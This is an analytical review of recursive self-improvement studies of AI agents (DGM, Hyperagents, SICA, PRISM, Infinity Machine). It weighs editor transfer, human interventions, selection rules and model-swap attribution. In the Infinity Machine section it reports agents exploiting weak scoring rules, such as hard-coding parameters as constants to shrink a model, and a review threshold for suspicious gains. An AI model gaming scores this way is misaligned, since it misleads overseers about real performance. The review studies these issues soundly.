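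Much of the improving editor's gain on paper review comes from fixing a formatting problem. The starting agent passes on whatever the model writes, which the scoring program can't read, so the agent scores 0.0 however good its judgments are. The researchers acknowledge this and describe part of the early improvement as learning the task's interface. Each paper is either accepted or rejected, so an agent that guessed in the right format would score about 0.5 if the test set has similar numbers of each. Fixing the format would then account for about 0.5 of the gain, and better reviewing for another 0.2 or so.

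A median of 0.0 means that the seed editor failed to make this repair in at least three of its five 100-round runs. This is a weakness in the seed editor, but it is very little evidence about whether an improved editor makes better edits once the format works. The researchers also searched on both tasks at once, and an agent that failed an early check on either task got zeros for the remaining tasks in both. An agent with a correct review format could therefore still get zeros if its robot rewards did not compile.

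The robot task is a better test, although many of the starting agent's reward functions failed to compile there too. The seed editor alone raised the score by about 0.15, roughly half of the full system's gain of about 0.31. Its share was not much higher in the DGM (19 of 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of 24 on Polyglot).

Run with the DGM's settings, the full system raised its score on the whole Polyglot benchmark from 0.084 to 0.267. That is a gain of about 18 points, against about 17 for the original DGM, so giving the editor control over what to change added little on coding tasks. On the other two kinds of task, the system's lead over a DGM that people had customized for them by hand was not significant.

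### Moving the editor to a new task

The best evidence in *Hyperagents* comes from an experiment that takes editors out of the runs that produced them. It uses a measure called improvement@k. Take an editor M and a solver A. M, which stays fixed, gets up to k rounds to produce new solvers from A and its descendants. The best of these, chosen on validation tasks, then takes the test:

improvement@k = (test score of the best new solver) − (test score of A)

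The researchers used k = 50 and a task that none of the earlier runs had included, grading solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems. A solver is right if its grade matches a human expert's.

From each of the five earlier runs, they took the agent whose descendants had improved on it the most, with less credit for gains that came many generations later. Each of these agents contains an editor and a solver, so they could transfer both parts, either one, or neither, and fill the gap with the seed version. The median values of improvement@50 were:

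| | Seed solver | Transferred solver |
|---|---|---|
| Seed editor | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Transferred editor | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all the benefit came with the editor. The left column avoids the diagonal problem because both editors start from the same solver and get the same number of rounds. Chen and colleagues audited papers up to 17 October 2026 and did not count *Hyperagents* as having made such a comparison, because its transfer experiment moved the solver and the editor together. The 3 November version of *Hyperagents* separates them.

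The researchers credit the difference to general working habits that the editors had built into their own code. One editor wrote a program that recorded each generation's scores and calculated whether they were rising. Another kept notes, writing in one that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next step should combine the two. Neither habit is specific to paper review, so both could help with maths grading.

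The formatting problem comes up in this experiment too. All the solvers scored 0.0 at the start, and the seed solver did so because it didn't give its grades in the required form. An editor that tracks results and remembers what went wrong will probably find this error sooner. Once it is fixed, a capable model may grade quite well without much further help.

The intervals suggest that an editor either got past the first obstacle and ended up around 0.6, or never got past it. With the transferred solver, the seed editor had a median gain of only 0.100, but the interval reaches 0.560, so in at least one run it did nearly as well as the transferred editors. The experiment has no baseline using a plain model with its answer format repaired, which would show how much of the 0.620 is real grading skill.

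Two further results address that question more directly. In one, the researchers started with ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by people, whose format already worked. After 200 rounds with a transferred editor, its test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700. On the complete grading benchmark, its accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601, while its average error hardly changed (0.178 to 0.175). An improved editor can evidently improve a good solver, but the gain here is 3 or 4 points rather than 62. The researchers don't report how the seed editor would have done from the same starting point.

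In the other, they ran the full system on maths grading for 200 rounds, this time letting the editors keep changing. Runs that started with transferred agents reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720), and runs that started with the seed agent reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680). The difference was not significant. The transferred agents improved faster at first, but the seed agent had nearly caught up by the end.

The researchers argue that progress gets harder at higher scores, so a small lead there may still matter, and they see support for the possibility that gains compound. They may be right, but the same result would appear if the transferred editors only got past the formatting problem faster. They also say that their experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

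### Where the two analyses disagree

Rong He found no sign that better agents make better edits, but *Hyperagents* found that evolved editors are much better than the seed editor. Part of this disagreement arises because the results concern different systems. On the DGM itself, the two agree. When *Hyperagents* transferred agents from the hand-customized DGM to maths grading, improvement@50 was 0.0, so those agents had learned nothing about editing that carried over. An agent that only implements o1's requests has little chance to learn how to choose changes.

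The two analyses also measure different things. Rong He averages the effect of every working edit. Improvement@50 depends on the best result in 50 rounds, which can rise while the average stays at zero, for instance because fewer edits break the agent. But this effect is fairly small. If edits average zero with a spread of 6.4 points, the best of 12 edits to the same agent gains about 10 points on average, and the best of 25 gains about 13. Doubling the share of working agents would not turn a gain of 0.0 into one of 0.620. That difference could easily come from an obstacle that only one editor gets past, or from a real ability to choose better changes.

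The papers disagree about what a fixed-editor ablation proves. Zhang and colleagues, and later *Hyperagents*, treat the gap between the full run and the fixed-editor run as evidence that the editor's improvement compounds. Rong He's analysis shows that such a gap can appear even when edits aren't getting better, because the seed agent breaks more and more of the agents it edits. This could have happened in the *Hyperagents* ablation too. The experiment that transferred only the editor is much harder to explain this way, so it is more convincing evidence despite its formatting problem.

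Few other groups have compared editors from the same starting point. Chen and colleagues found 26 papers that describe their own system as recursively self-improving and claim that its improvement procedure got better. Of these, 23 report a related comparison, and the proposed method won in 22. Only four started an earlier and a later editor from identical code with the same budget. One is STOP, whose result Chen and colleagues class as mixed. Another, MetaRSI, had the original editor improve one copy of a released system and an updated editor improve a second copy. The updated editor's copy gained 7.2 points and the original editor's copy gained 4.9.

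*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a similar comparison, which its researchers call the ignition test. They took the best agent from 50 rounds of self-improvement and used it as the starting solver in two sets of runs. The evolved agent also did the editing in one set, while the human-built agent that had started the process did the editing in the other. After three runs of 50 rounds each, the researchers judged the result inconclusive. The evolved agent was not obviously worse at editing, but they could not show that it was better. Their own rule is that an evolved agent should take over the editing only if it edits more effectively than the agent that produced it, so on this evidence the human-built agent would remain the editor.

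## What people supply before, during and after a run

In the ignition test, a human-built agent still did the editing, but people supply much more than that agent. Before a run, they write the first agent and its instructions, decide what the editor may change, and choose the rule that picks winners. During it, they may fix bugs, restart the run or reword a prompt, and afterwards they decide which result to publish. Researchers have measured a few of these contributions and found some to be as large as anything the editor did, but many others leave no record.

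### The starting agent

The agent in the SICA paper, by Robeyns and colleagues, started with tools for files, shell commands and arithmetic, a tool that summarised the results of every earlier agent, and three sub-agents. The coding sub-agent's prompt set out a full workflow: read the documentation, find the relevant files, try a design on a toy example, make the smallest edit that does the job, test the program end to end, and clean up. The paper's main text calls the agent sophisticated, which is more accurate than a figure caption's description of it as starting from the minimal code it needs to improve itself.

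At first, SICA could change a file only by overwriting all of it, and one of the benchmarks in its run tested file editing. It soon wrote tools that edit by diff or by line range. Its score on that benchmark rose from 0.82 to 0.96 in six rounds, then varied between 0.86 and 0.94. The agent wrote those tools itself, but people had built the starting agent without them and chosen a benchmark that exposed the gap.

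The DGM's seed agent had the same gap, and its descendants filled it with better edit tools. The seed agent in *Hyperagents* has an equivalent tool from the start. So something agents discover in one run can be supplied by people in a later one, wherever the designers got the idea.

This makes the size of a gain hard to interpret, because it depends on how much people left out of the starting agent. Yu and colleagues come closest to measuring this effect, with runs in which Gemini edited its own harness from two starting points. On held-out tasks, the more developed harness began 1.8 points ahead of the minimal one and finished 1.3 points ahead. Editing therefore appeared to close about a quarter of the gap, though differences this small could be noise.

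### Rewriting the instructions for a new kind of task

The DGM's prompt for its diagnoser is entirely about coding, including the GitHub issue it contains and the plan the diagnoser must write. The *Hyperagents* researchers ran the DGM with this prompt on the two new tasks in their study, paper review and robot reward design, and then rewrote the prompt by hand. The new prompt contains the code of both the editing agent and the task agent, a description of the task and a report of the results, and the plan may improve either agent. Much of the other wording is the same.

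The table gives median test scores over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column gives scores for solutions that people wrote without any search. For paper review, the solution is the reviewer from The AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes research papers. For the robot, it is a reward function that simply rewards height.

| | Start | Original DGM | Hand-customized DGM | DGM-H | Written by people |
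|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.630 |
| Robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) | 0.348 |

The hand-customized DGM beat the original on both tasks (p < 0.05). Rewriting one prompt turned a system that made no progress into one that made most of the progress any version made.

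The paper-review figure overstates how much the customization helped, though, because the starting agent scored zero due to the format of its answers, and guessing in the right format would probably score about 0.5. The original DGM's interval reaches 0.510, which suggests that at least one run fixed the format and then did little better than guessing. If so, the new prompt mostly helped the system get past the formatting problem. Even with that prompt, the system's median was below the hand-written reviewer's.

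The robot task is more informative. Its final test measures torso height. Rewarding torso height produces a robot that stands as tall as it can and scores 0.348, while a better reward function makes it jump. The customized DGM's median score is also 0.348, and the researchers say its agents often got stuck on standing tall. DGM-H, which lets the editor rewrite its own procedure, almost always got the robot to jump.

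Even so, the scores of DGM-H and the hand-customized DGM did not differ significantly on either task. With only five runs each, this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. The results suggest that an editor that can rewrite its own instructions, starting from a single sentence telling it to modify any part of the codebase, did at least as well as an editor following instructions that people had tailored to the task.

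That removes one human contribution, but people still chose the task data, the model, the number of rounds, and the scoring and selection rules.

### Goals that people named in advance

In the DGM's SWE-bench runs, the designers also set some of the goals. If at least 10% of the parent's tasks had ended in an empty patch, there was a 25% chance that the round's goal was to fix empty patches. If that goal wasn't chosen, there was a 25% chance that the goal was to cope with randomness in the agent's results. If neither was chosen and the parent had run out of context on a failed task, there was a 25% chance that the goal was to handle long contexts. If none of these goals was chosen, the system drew a failed task for o1 to diagnose. The designers therefore set the goal in at least a quarter of rounds, and in about 58% when the parent had enough empty patches and had also run out of context.

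Across the three SWE-bench runs, Rong He found that edits pursuing a named goal raised the score by 0.34 points on average and edits based on a diagnosed failure raised it by 0.33, so human direction made almost no difference to the average effect of an edit.

The assigned goal did change what the edits were about. Among working children tested on at least 50 tasks, every one with the empty-patch goal produced fewer empty patches than its parent. The average drop was 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for children with other assignments. Every child with the context goal also hit the context limit less often. But an agent that stops submitting empty patches may submit wrong ones instead, and then its score stays the same.

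The context goal was also harder to carry out. Only 18% of attempts at it produced a working child that got as far as 50 tasks, compared with 40% of other attempts. Rong He therefore also counted every attempt, including those that broke the agent. On that count, naming a goal raised the chance of a working child with less of the named problem by 10 percentage points for empty patches and 3 for context length. Either increase could easily be chance (p = 0.21 and 0.36).

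An average can hide a rare edit that matters a lot, and selection favors such edits. Two of the DGM's edits, retrying after an empty patch and choosing among several solutions, look very much like responses to the named goals. Choosing among several solutions is an obvious way to cope with randomness. If the goals prompted these edits, the designers' help added far more than a hundredth of a point, but comparing averages can't show whether the goals did.

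### Limits on what the editor may write

Zhao and colleagues restricted the changes that PRISM could make to middleware. Each change has to take one of three forms that people specified:

- A silent correction repairs a malformed argument before the tool runs.
- An error block stops a bad call and returns a clear error message, so that the model can try again.
- A prerequisite block checks the conversation so far before it lets a call through. It might, for example, hold back a refund until the agent has looked up the order.

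The editor still writes the code that decides when each guard applies. The same three forms produced entirely different rules on BFCL and Retail, with no tool names in common. On Telecom, a third benchmark, the harness examined had no middleware, and the fix was in the prompt instead.

The researchers removed PRISM's parts one at a time to find out what each contributes. The table shows the mean gain on held-out tasks, in points.

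| Version | BFCL | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRISM | 14.2 | 14.9 | 10.1 |
| Editor may write any middleware | 6.5 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| No sorting of failures into prompt problems and middleware problems | 5.3 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| No combining of two edited harnesses | 11.8 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| No record of failures from earlier rounds | 10.0 | 12.8 | −0.3 |
| Selection tasks consulted only at the end | 10.7 | 12.9 | 1.4 |

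Lifting the restriction on middleware reduced the gain by more than half on BFCL and by about two-thirds on Retail. It also made the search riskier. On Retail, the worst batch went from a gain of 5.4 points to a loss of 4.7, and a quarter of the runs no longer gained anything. The Telecom results are less reliable because the researchers scored full PRISM there differently from the other versions.

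These losses aren't shares of the total gain, since on Retail they add up to 34.1 points, more than twice that gain. The three forms also aren't enough by themselves, since two other search methods given the same forms gained only 1.4 and 8.3 points on Retail.

Still, people designed everything in the table. The model wrote all the guards, but on Retail it got less than a third of the gain when it also had to decide what a guard should look like.

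### The rule that picks winners

Selection rules also carry their designers' preferences. SICA chooses its next editor by this formula, in which Robeyns and colleagues set the weights by hand:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 s))

If the agent runs out of time, its U is halved. An agent that gives up at once and spends nothing gets 0.5, the same as one that solves the task but spends $10 and takes just under five minutes. This scoring strongly favours speed, which is consistent with the early gains from faster file editing.

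The original DGM chooses parents using weights that depend on how far each agent's score is from a fixed 50%. When scores are high, this rule barely favors better agents. For example, agents at 90% and 70% with no children get weights of 0.98 and 0.88. The version in *Hyperagents* replaces the 50% with the average of the three best scores so far. If that average is 88%, the same two agents get 0.55 and 0.14. People made this improvement, although *Hyperagents* also describes preliminary runs in which the system edits its own rule for choosing parents.

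People's design choices can matter more than the editor. In the DGM's ablations on SWE-bench, removing the archive lowered the score far more than freezing the editor did.

### Changes in the middle of a run

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes in unusual detail what a person did while the system was running. The system works on research problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a smaller quantum circuit. Each Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent spends up to an hour on a solution, and later agents build on the better solutions. In a separate loop, Claude Opus 5.5 can edit the harness, including the prompts, the tools and a file of advice. The agents cannot change the scoring code or the budget.

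The system accepts an edit to the harness only if the edit changes at most 12 files, does not lower the score by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of test tasks, and leaves the harness costing at most 1.5 times as much to run. If an edit raises the score by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the system sets it aside until a person has reviewed it.

Ganesan calls this an anomaly threshold, presumably because a sudden large gain is more likely to come from a trick than from a breakthrough. The agents did exploit weak scoring rules four times, usually within a single round. When the task was to build the smallest model that could add ten-digit numbers, one agent cut a model from five parameters to one by turning the other four into constants in the code.

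The review rule for suspiciously large gains never applied. The gate graded only one edit, which added four lines of advice that the system had drawn from its own earlier runs. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set of tasks and stayed at a perfect 1.000 on the other, but the cost doubled, so the gate rejected the edit. All the Infinity Machine's discoveries therefore came from the harness it started with. The rule could not have applied to any edit of that harness on those tasks, because a score of 0.927 leaves room for a gain of only 0.073, which is below the rule's threshold.

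After each session, Ganesan, who ran the system, updated the agents' notes with a table of what they had already measured. This was the main way that lessons carried over from one session to the next. Three times, Ganesan also wrote new strategies, which are short instructions that the system gives its agents.

These changes seem to have mattered a great deal. One problem, from quantum computing theory, was to lower a known upper bound of 12. The first session made no progress, and two of its six agents never ran a search. Ganesan then replaced the general-purpose strategies with mathematical ones, such as building candidates from symmetric pieces. The next session lowered the bound to 10. The successful agent had drawn one of the new strategies and was following a direction the notes had listed as untried.

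Neither this case nor a similar one in language-model design is a controlled comparison. The later sessions had better notes as well as new strategies, each session had only three to six agents, and Ganesan did not repeat any session.

Some human interventions supplied no design ideas but still decided the outcome. In a chip-design task, agents had to cut the energy that a circuit uses per operation. Ganesan cancelled the first launch before any agent ran because the scoring scale was inverted and gave the original design full marks. In the next session, the score reached its maximum at half the original energy. The first two agents passed that point, so the others could not improve the score, and one of the later agents submitted its starting design unchanged. Ganesan stopped the session, extended the scale and restarted from the best design so far. Energy per operation had fallen from 578.9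 to 274.9 femtojoules before the correction, and fell to 128.8 after it.

Ganesan also tried three runs with no human step after launch, in which agents chose the problem, wrote and audited the scoring program, searched, and reported the result. All three only matched an existing record. The runs with a person involved did better, but they worked on different problems, and each of these three got only one short search. These runs also had some human help, since after the first one Ganesan supplied the mathematical strategies and told each of the other two which table of records to work on.

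One of these runs does show what a person can add by paying attention. The agent that wrote the scoring program inverted the scale, the same mistake that Ganesan made on the chip task, but this time none of the automatic checks detected it. The task was to build a sorting network with fewer than 180 comparisons. A network with 179 would have scored 0.364, below the existing record's 0.455, so the system would not have reported a new record.

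Other groups say less about this stage. Robeyns and colleagues built a web interface for watching SICA work, but their account of the results doesn't mention anyone stepping in, so readers can't tell whether anyone did. *Hyperagents* reports that people oversaw all the experiments. The published logs contain every prompt, tool call, code change and result, but that list doesn't include the overseers' actions.

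### Picking the result afterwards

After a run, someone has to choose which number to report. That choice can reverse a comparison, as it did when Zhao and colleagues compared PRISM with a hill-climbing search that could write any middleware. Gains are in points on held-out tasks.

| Benchmark and method | Best run | Mean | Worst batch | Runs that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, hill climbing | 23.0 | 3.2 | −13.5 | 58% |
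| Retail, PRISM | 21.6 | 14.9 | 5.4 | 100% |
| Telecom, hill climbing | 20.3 | 0.3 | −13.5 | 25% |
| Telecom, PRISM | 13.5 | 10.1 | 6.8 | 100% |

If two teams each published only their best run, hill climbing would look like the better method on both benchmarks. But a single hill-climbing run on Telecom would probably produce a harness no better than the original.

The choice of which agent from a run to report also matters. SICA's headline score of 53% on SWE-bench Verified comes from the second-to-last of its 15 edited agents, while the last seven average about 45%. With 50 tasks, one standard error is about 7 points, so a peak 8 points above the average is roughly what luck would produce.

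The choice of benchmark also affects how large the gain looks. SICA ran on four benchmarks in that experiment. Its score rose by 36 points on SWE-bench Verified, 12 on file editing and 2 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and fell by a point on finding definitions in a codebase. Robeyns and colleagues report all four results, but the abstract leads with SWE-bench Verified, where the gain was largest.

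People may also combine results from different agents. One of the Infinity Machine's tasks was to adapt 26 quantum circuits to a particular chip while adding as few gates as possible. The reported total of 12,087 added gates combines different agents' results on individual circuits. This total is a legitimate answer to the problem, but it overstates what a single agent achieved.

Changing the scoring rule can also alter earlier results. Ganesan counted 104 agent runs across the fourteen problems that a person had set up. The agent beat its starting solution in 39 of them, but eight of those gains came wholly or partly from scoring rules that Ganesan later repaired. In a search for planets in telescope data, agents had filled a catalogue with glitches and other dubious signals. A stricter rule lowered the same catalogue's score from 94.5 to 30.5.

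### Adding ideas and blocking them

These interventions weaken a claim of self-improvement much more when they add ideas to the system than when they only stop something. A strategy such as "build candidates from symmetric pieces" can lead the search to ones it would not have reached. If a reviewer can only reject edits, every line of the final agent is still the editor's work.

Rejecting edits is a form of selection, which can raise scores even when the average edit does nothing. Given the spread that Rong He estimated for the DGM's edits, a person who reliably picked the better of two would gain about 3.6 points per choice on average. A reviewer who reads the code and approves only promising edits may raise scores this way without suggesting any changes.

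Whether rejecting edits can explain a rise in the score depends on why they were rejected. The Infinity Machine's gate turned down an edit for costing too much, even though it had scored slightly higher. A reviewer who rejects cheating, or edits that touch the scoring code, will mostly lower the reported score or leave it unchanged. Rejections for these reasons can't explain a rise, but rejections based on whether an edit looks good can.

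Rules can also supply ideas. PRISM's three forms of middleware are nominally just restrictions, but they also give the editor information about how an experienced engineer would repair a bad tool call, and that information added 10 points on Retail. One way to identify such a rule is to ask whether knowing it would help somebody write a better edit. A rule to check the conversation history before allowing a call would help, but a ban on changing the scoring code would not.

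SICA's overseer, a language model that checks on the agent every 30 seconds by default, can block work that has gone badly off course by cancelling it, and can also send the agent advice. People wrote some of that advice into the overseer's prompt, which says that an agent working on its own code should test a new copy, not the tools it is currently running on. The agent therefore did not have to discover this useful engineering practice itself.

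A rejection can also become a hint if the editor can read the reason for it. Bug fixes are neither rejections nor hints. Correcting the scale on the chip task gave the agents no information about chips, but the search could not have got much further without the correction.

Since the same action can help in different ways, a report should let readers judge for themselves. A useful log of interventions would record:

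- The time of each change, with the harness, prompts and scoring code before and after it, so that somebody else could restart from that point and leave the change out.
- What the person had seen beforehand. Advice from someone who has looked at the held-out results can leak those results into the run.
- The exact text that went to the agents, and whether the winning edits followed it. Ganesan does this for four of the discoveries. Two used an approach that appeared nowhere in the notes, and two followed directions that the notes had listed as untried.
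- Rejected edits, the reason for each rejection, and whether the editor could read it.
- New scores for old agents whenever the scoring changes. The Infinity Machine now stores the raw output of its scoring programs and recalculates the scores when someone corrects a scale.
- Every run that people cancelled, restarted or left out. A restart gives the system another chance to be lucky, even if the cause was only a crash. Ganesan lists 33 sessions, including one that the computer killed for lack of memory and several that a person cancelled.

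The log should also record who gets credit for each change. Ganesan counts the hand-written strategies as human changes to the system, even though the agents' failures prompted them, and concludes that the runs give no evidence yet that the Infinity Machine improves itself.

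## What happens when the underlying model changes

Nearly all the comparisons so far kept the solver's model fixed, so a rise in the score had to come from the harness or from luck. If the model changes, it could also explain the rise. The change may go unnoticed, so that the "after" agent runs on a better model than the "before" agent and the harness gets credit for the model's contribution. Researchers may also swap the model on purpose after a run, to test whether the improved harness helps other models.

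### When the model changes along the way

The harness usually names the solver's model in one line, so an editor that can rewrite the harness may be able to switch the model. Gödel Agent began calling GPT-4o once its builders lifted its restrictions. MetaShare's switch to a different OpenAI model accounted for 11 of the 17 points it gained. The change can also come from outside the system, since a project that lasts several months may score its starting agent on one model and its final agent on that model's successor.

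How badly this distorts the result depends on the two models. Yu and colleagues tested each of four releases of Google's Gemini on held-out Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, first with an unedited harness and then with a harness found by a separate search on that release.

| Solver's model | Unedited harness | After the search | Gain from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 21.4% | 3.6 |
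| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.2% | 73.3% | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.2% | 88.9% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89.7% | 95.6% | 5.9 |

If a team scored the unedited harness on Gemini 2.5 Flash, ran a search, and scored the result on 3.5 Flash, it would report a gain of 55.5 points, of which 52.4 would come from the model. The same mistake with 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon would matter much less, because the model accounts for only 2.5 of the 8.4 points. The search accounts for the rest, and it removed over half of the failures that remained after the upgrade.

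### The DGM's gain as a two-by-two

Zhang and colleagues took the seed agent and the best agent from the DGM's SWE-bench run, which had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and also ran both on its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Together with the original results, that gives four scores:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 20.0% | 19.0% | −1.0 |
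| Evolved agent | 50.0% | 59.5% | +9.5 |
| Gain from the harness | +30.0 | +40.5 | |

The score rises by 39.5 points from the old agent on the old model to the new agent on the new model. The harness's share of that rise depends on which change comes first, and either order gives a correct account. If the harness changes first, it adds 30.0 points and the model then adds 9.5. If the model changes first, the score falls by 1.0 point, and the harness then adds 40.5, which is more than the entire rise.

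Game theory offers a way to settle on one number. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members, averages what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. Two members can join in only two orders, so the sums are short:

harness = ½ × [(50.0 − 20.0) + (59.5 − 19.0)] = 35.25

model = ½ × [(19.0 − 20.0) + (59.5 − 50.0)] = 4.25

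The two shares add up to 39.5, as they should. But the average hides something. The new harness alone adds 30.0 points and the new model alone takes away 1.0, so someone who tested each change separately would expect 29.0 points from making both. The actual gain is 10.5 points larger:

interaction = 59.5 − 50.0 − 19.0 + 20.0 = 10.5

Those 10.5 points appear only when both things change, and the Shapley value gives half to each by convention.

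The seed agent's whole-file edit tool may explain the interaction, though nobody has tested this. If that tool was limiting the agent, a better model couldn't help much until the harness had a better one.

The arithmetic also assumes that all four scores come from the same tasks. The runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 200 tasks, and under the DGM's staged testing the best agent would have attempted 200 as well. The seed agent's 20.0% may come from only 60 tasks, because the procedure stops there for an agent that solves fewer than 40% of them, and Zhang and colleagues don't state whether they made an exception. The two sets differ in content, since 25 of the first 60 tasks come from Sphinx, a documentation tool, and none of the other 140 do. If the seed agent's score on all 200 were really 23%, the average shares of the harness and the model would each fall by 1.5 points, and the interaction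 would grow to 13.5 points.

Chance is a bigger worry for the interaction. If each score has about 3 points of noise, the upper limit from Rong He's analysis of the logs, then the interaction, which combines four scores, has about 6. The measured interaction of 10.5 points is less than twice that. The harness's average share has only about 3 points of noise, so there is little doubt that the harness accounted for most of the gain in this comparison.

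### The same edits on other models

Zhang and colleagues also ran both agents on o3-mini, and did a similar test with the agents from the Polyglot run.

| Benchmark | Solver's model | Seed agent | Evolved agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
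| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

On SWE-bench, the three models start within 4 points of one another, but the same edits raise their scores by 10 to 40.5 points, depending on the model. A model's score with a bare harness is evidently a poor guide to how much a better harness will help it.

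The Polyglot agent hardly helped the Claude models. The 1.3-point gain amounts to three more exercises solved out of 225. Zhang and colleagues take these results as a sign that the improvements carry over to other models, but a gain that small is weak support for that.

On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no edits to the harness, raises the score from 14.2% to 32.0%, a slightly larger gain than 80 rounds of editing produced. Making both changes gives 33.3%. The Shapley shares are 8.9 points for the harness and 10.2 for the model, and the interaction is −15.2. The new harness and the new Claude model mostly fixed the same failures on Polyglot, whereas on SWE-bench each increased the gain from the other.

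Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Polyglot edits, which brought o3-mini's score to within 1.3 points of what Claude scored with the seed agent. The edits may have spelled out habits that Claude already had and o3-mini lacked. Or o3-mini may have had trouble with the seed agent's tools that Claude never had, in which case a weaker model could have written the fix too.

### Transfer does not assign credit

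When an evolved harness helps a model that the run never used, the edits can't just be workarounds for one model's quirks. A transfer test also gives some protection against luck. The DGM chose its best agent by its scores on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 50.0% may be slightly too high, but the scores on Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't affect that choice.

But a transfer test can't show who deserves credit for the edits. On each benchmark, the evolved agent contains the same edits whichever model runs it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them from o1's suggestions. If a human engineer had written the same edit tool by hand, the scores would have been the same. Measuring o1's contribution requires replacing o1 rather than the model that runs the agent.

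The SWE-bench transfer also reused the 200 tasks on which the DGM had chosen its agent, and an edit that suits those tasks in particular would help any model on them. Zhang and colleagues checked for this separately by moving agents between benchmarks. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the seed agent. The seed agent's score is the one with o3-mini, so the model apparently changed along with the benchmark, which makes this a harder test than either change alone. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 1.8 points higher than the one from the SWE-bench run, so most of the edits that helped o3-mini there seem to have been general, such as better tools for editing files. In the other direction, the Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench against the seed agent's 20.0%, a gain close to the noise.

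### Harnesses that did worse on a new model

Results from newer models are less encouraging. Yu and colleagues evolved harnesses for coding, text classification, office work and engineering design with Claude Opus 5.5 as the solver, then ran them on Gemini 3.8 Flash. In all four areas, Gemini scored lower with the evolved harness than with the unedited one. The loss was 0.6 points in text classification and 5.5 in office work (from 73.89 to 68.41).

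A further test continued Gemini's harness search from the inherited harness for ten more rounds and compared it with a search of the same length from the unedited harness. The search from the inherited harness ended with worse results in three of the four areas, so the advice to "start from the best agent you have" would have been wrong there.

It helped to pass on the reasons for the edits as well. Yu and colleagues recorded the problem each edit addressed, its predicted result and its actual result. With this record, the continued search beat every alternative in all four areas, scoring 3.6 to 11.3 points higher than the search that had only the harness. In office work it reached 84.75, against 73.42 without the record. This is probably because an editor who knows why a line is there can tell whether the new model still needs it. Each area had only a single run, so the individual margins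 are rough.

A related experiment tested whether one harness can serve several models. It used Grok 4.20, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as solvers on text classification and averaged their scores on held-out examples.

| Harness | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.28 |
| Evolved separately for each model, each used on its own model | 75.20 |
| Evolved on Opus only, used on all three | 72.24 |
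| Evolved on Gemini only, used on all three | 71.24 |
| Evolved on Grok only, used on all three | 66.84 |
| Evolved with feedback from all three | 75.24 |

Each harness evolved on a single model averaged worse across the group than the unedited harness, even though that average includes the model it was evolved on. If the harnesses in the second row are the same ones as in the next three, a harness averaged about 67.6 on models it wasn't evolved on, nearly 6 points below the unedited harness, but gained about 2 points on its own model. Using feedback from all three models avoided the loss and matched the separate harnesses, so the loss came from tuning to one model, not from sharing a harness.

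Reusing a harness worked better across successive releases from one company. Yu and colleagues carried a harness and its record of edits through the four Gemini releases, continuing the search on each. The continued search finished 3.5 points ahead of a fresh search on 3.5 Flash and 1.6 points ahead on 3.8 Flash, but 0.8 points behind on 4 Argon.

The DGM's evolved harness helped a newer Claude model a great deal, while the harnesses evolved on Opus hurt Gemini. The different starting points may explain much of this. The DGM's seed agent lacked tools that would help almost any model. Gemini 3.8 Flash already solved most of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks with an unedited harness, so the harness had fewer such gaps left to fix in coding, and the edits made for Opus may have been more specific to Opus.

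Developers who frequently change models have to retune the harness each time. In *AutoSaddler*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason to automate the tuning. Their system raised scores by 9.0 to 10.0 points on three agent benchmarks. It chose the final harness using one set of tasks and scored it once on another.

### Which solvers gain most

The DGM's transfers raise the question of why some models get more from a harness than others. Lin and colleagues, who found that different editors produced similar gains, also varied the solver. They tested six solvers, each with three editors (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B). The table gives each solver's best gain across the three editors, in points, followed by its starting pass rate, in percent.

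| Solver | SWE-bench gain | MCP-Atlas gain | SkillsBench gain | SWE-bench start | MCP-Atlas start | SkillsBench start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 20.7 | 25.0 | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 26.2 | 28.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 15.1 | 66.0 | 42.4 | 5.8 |
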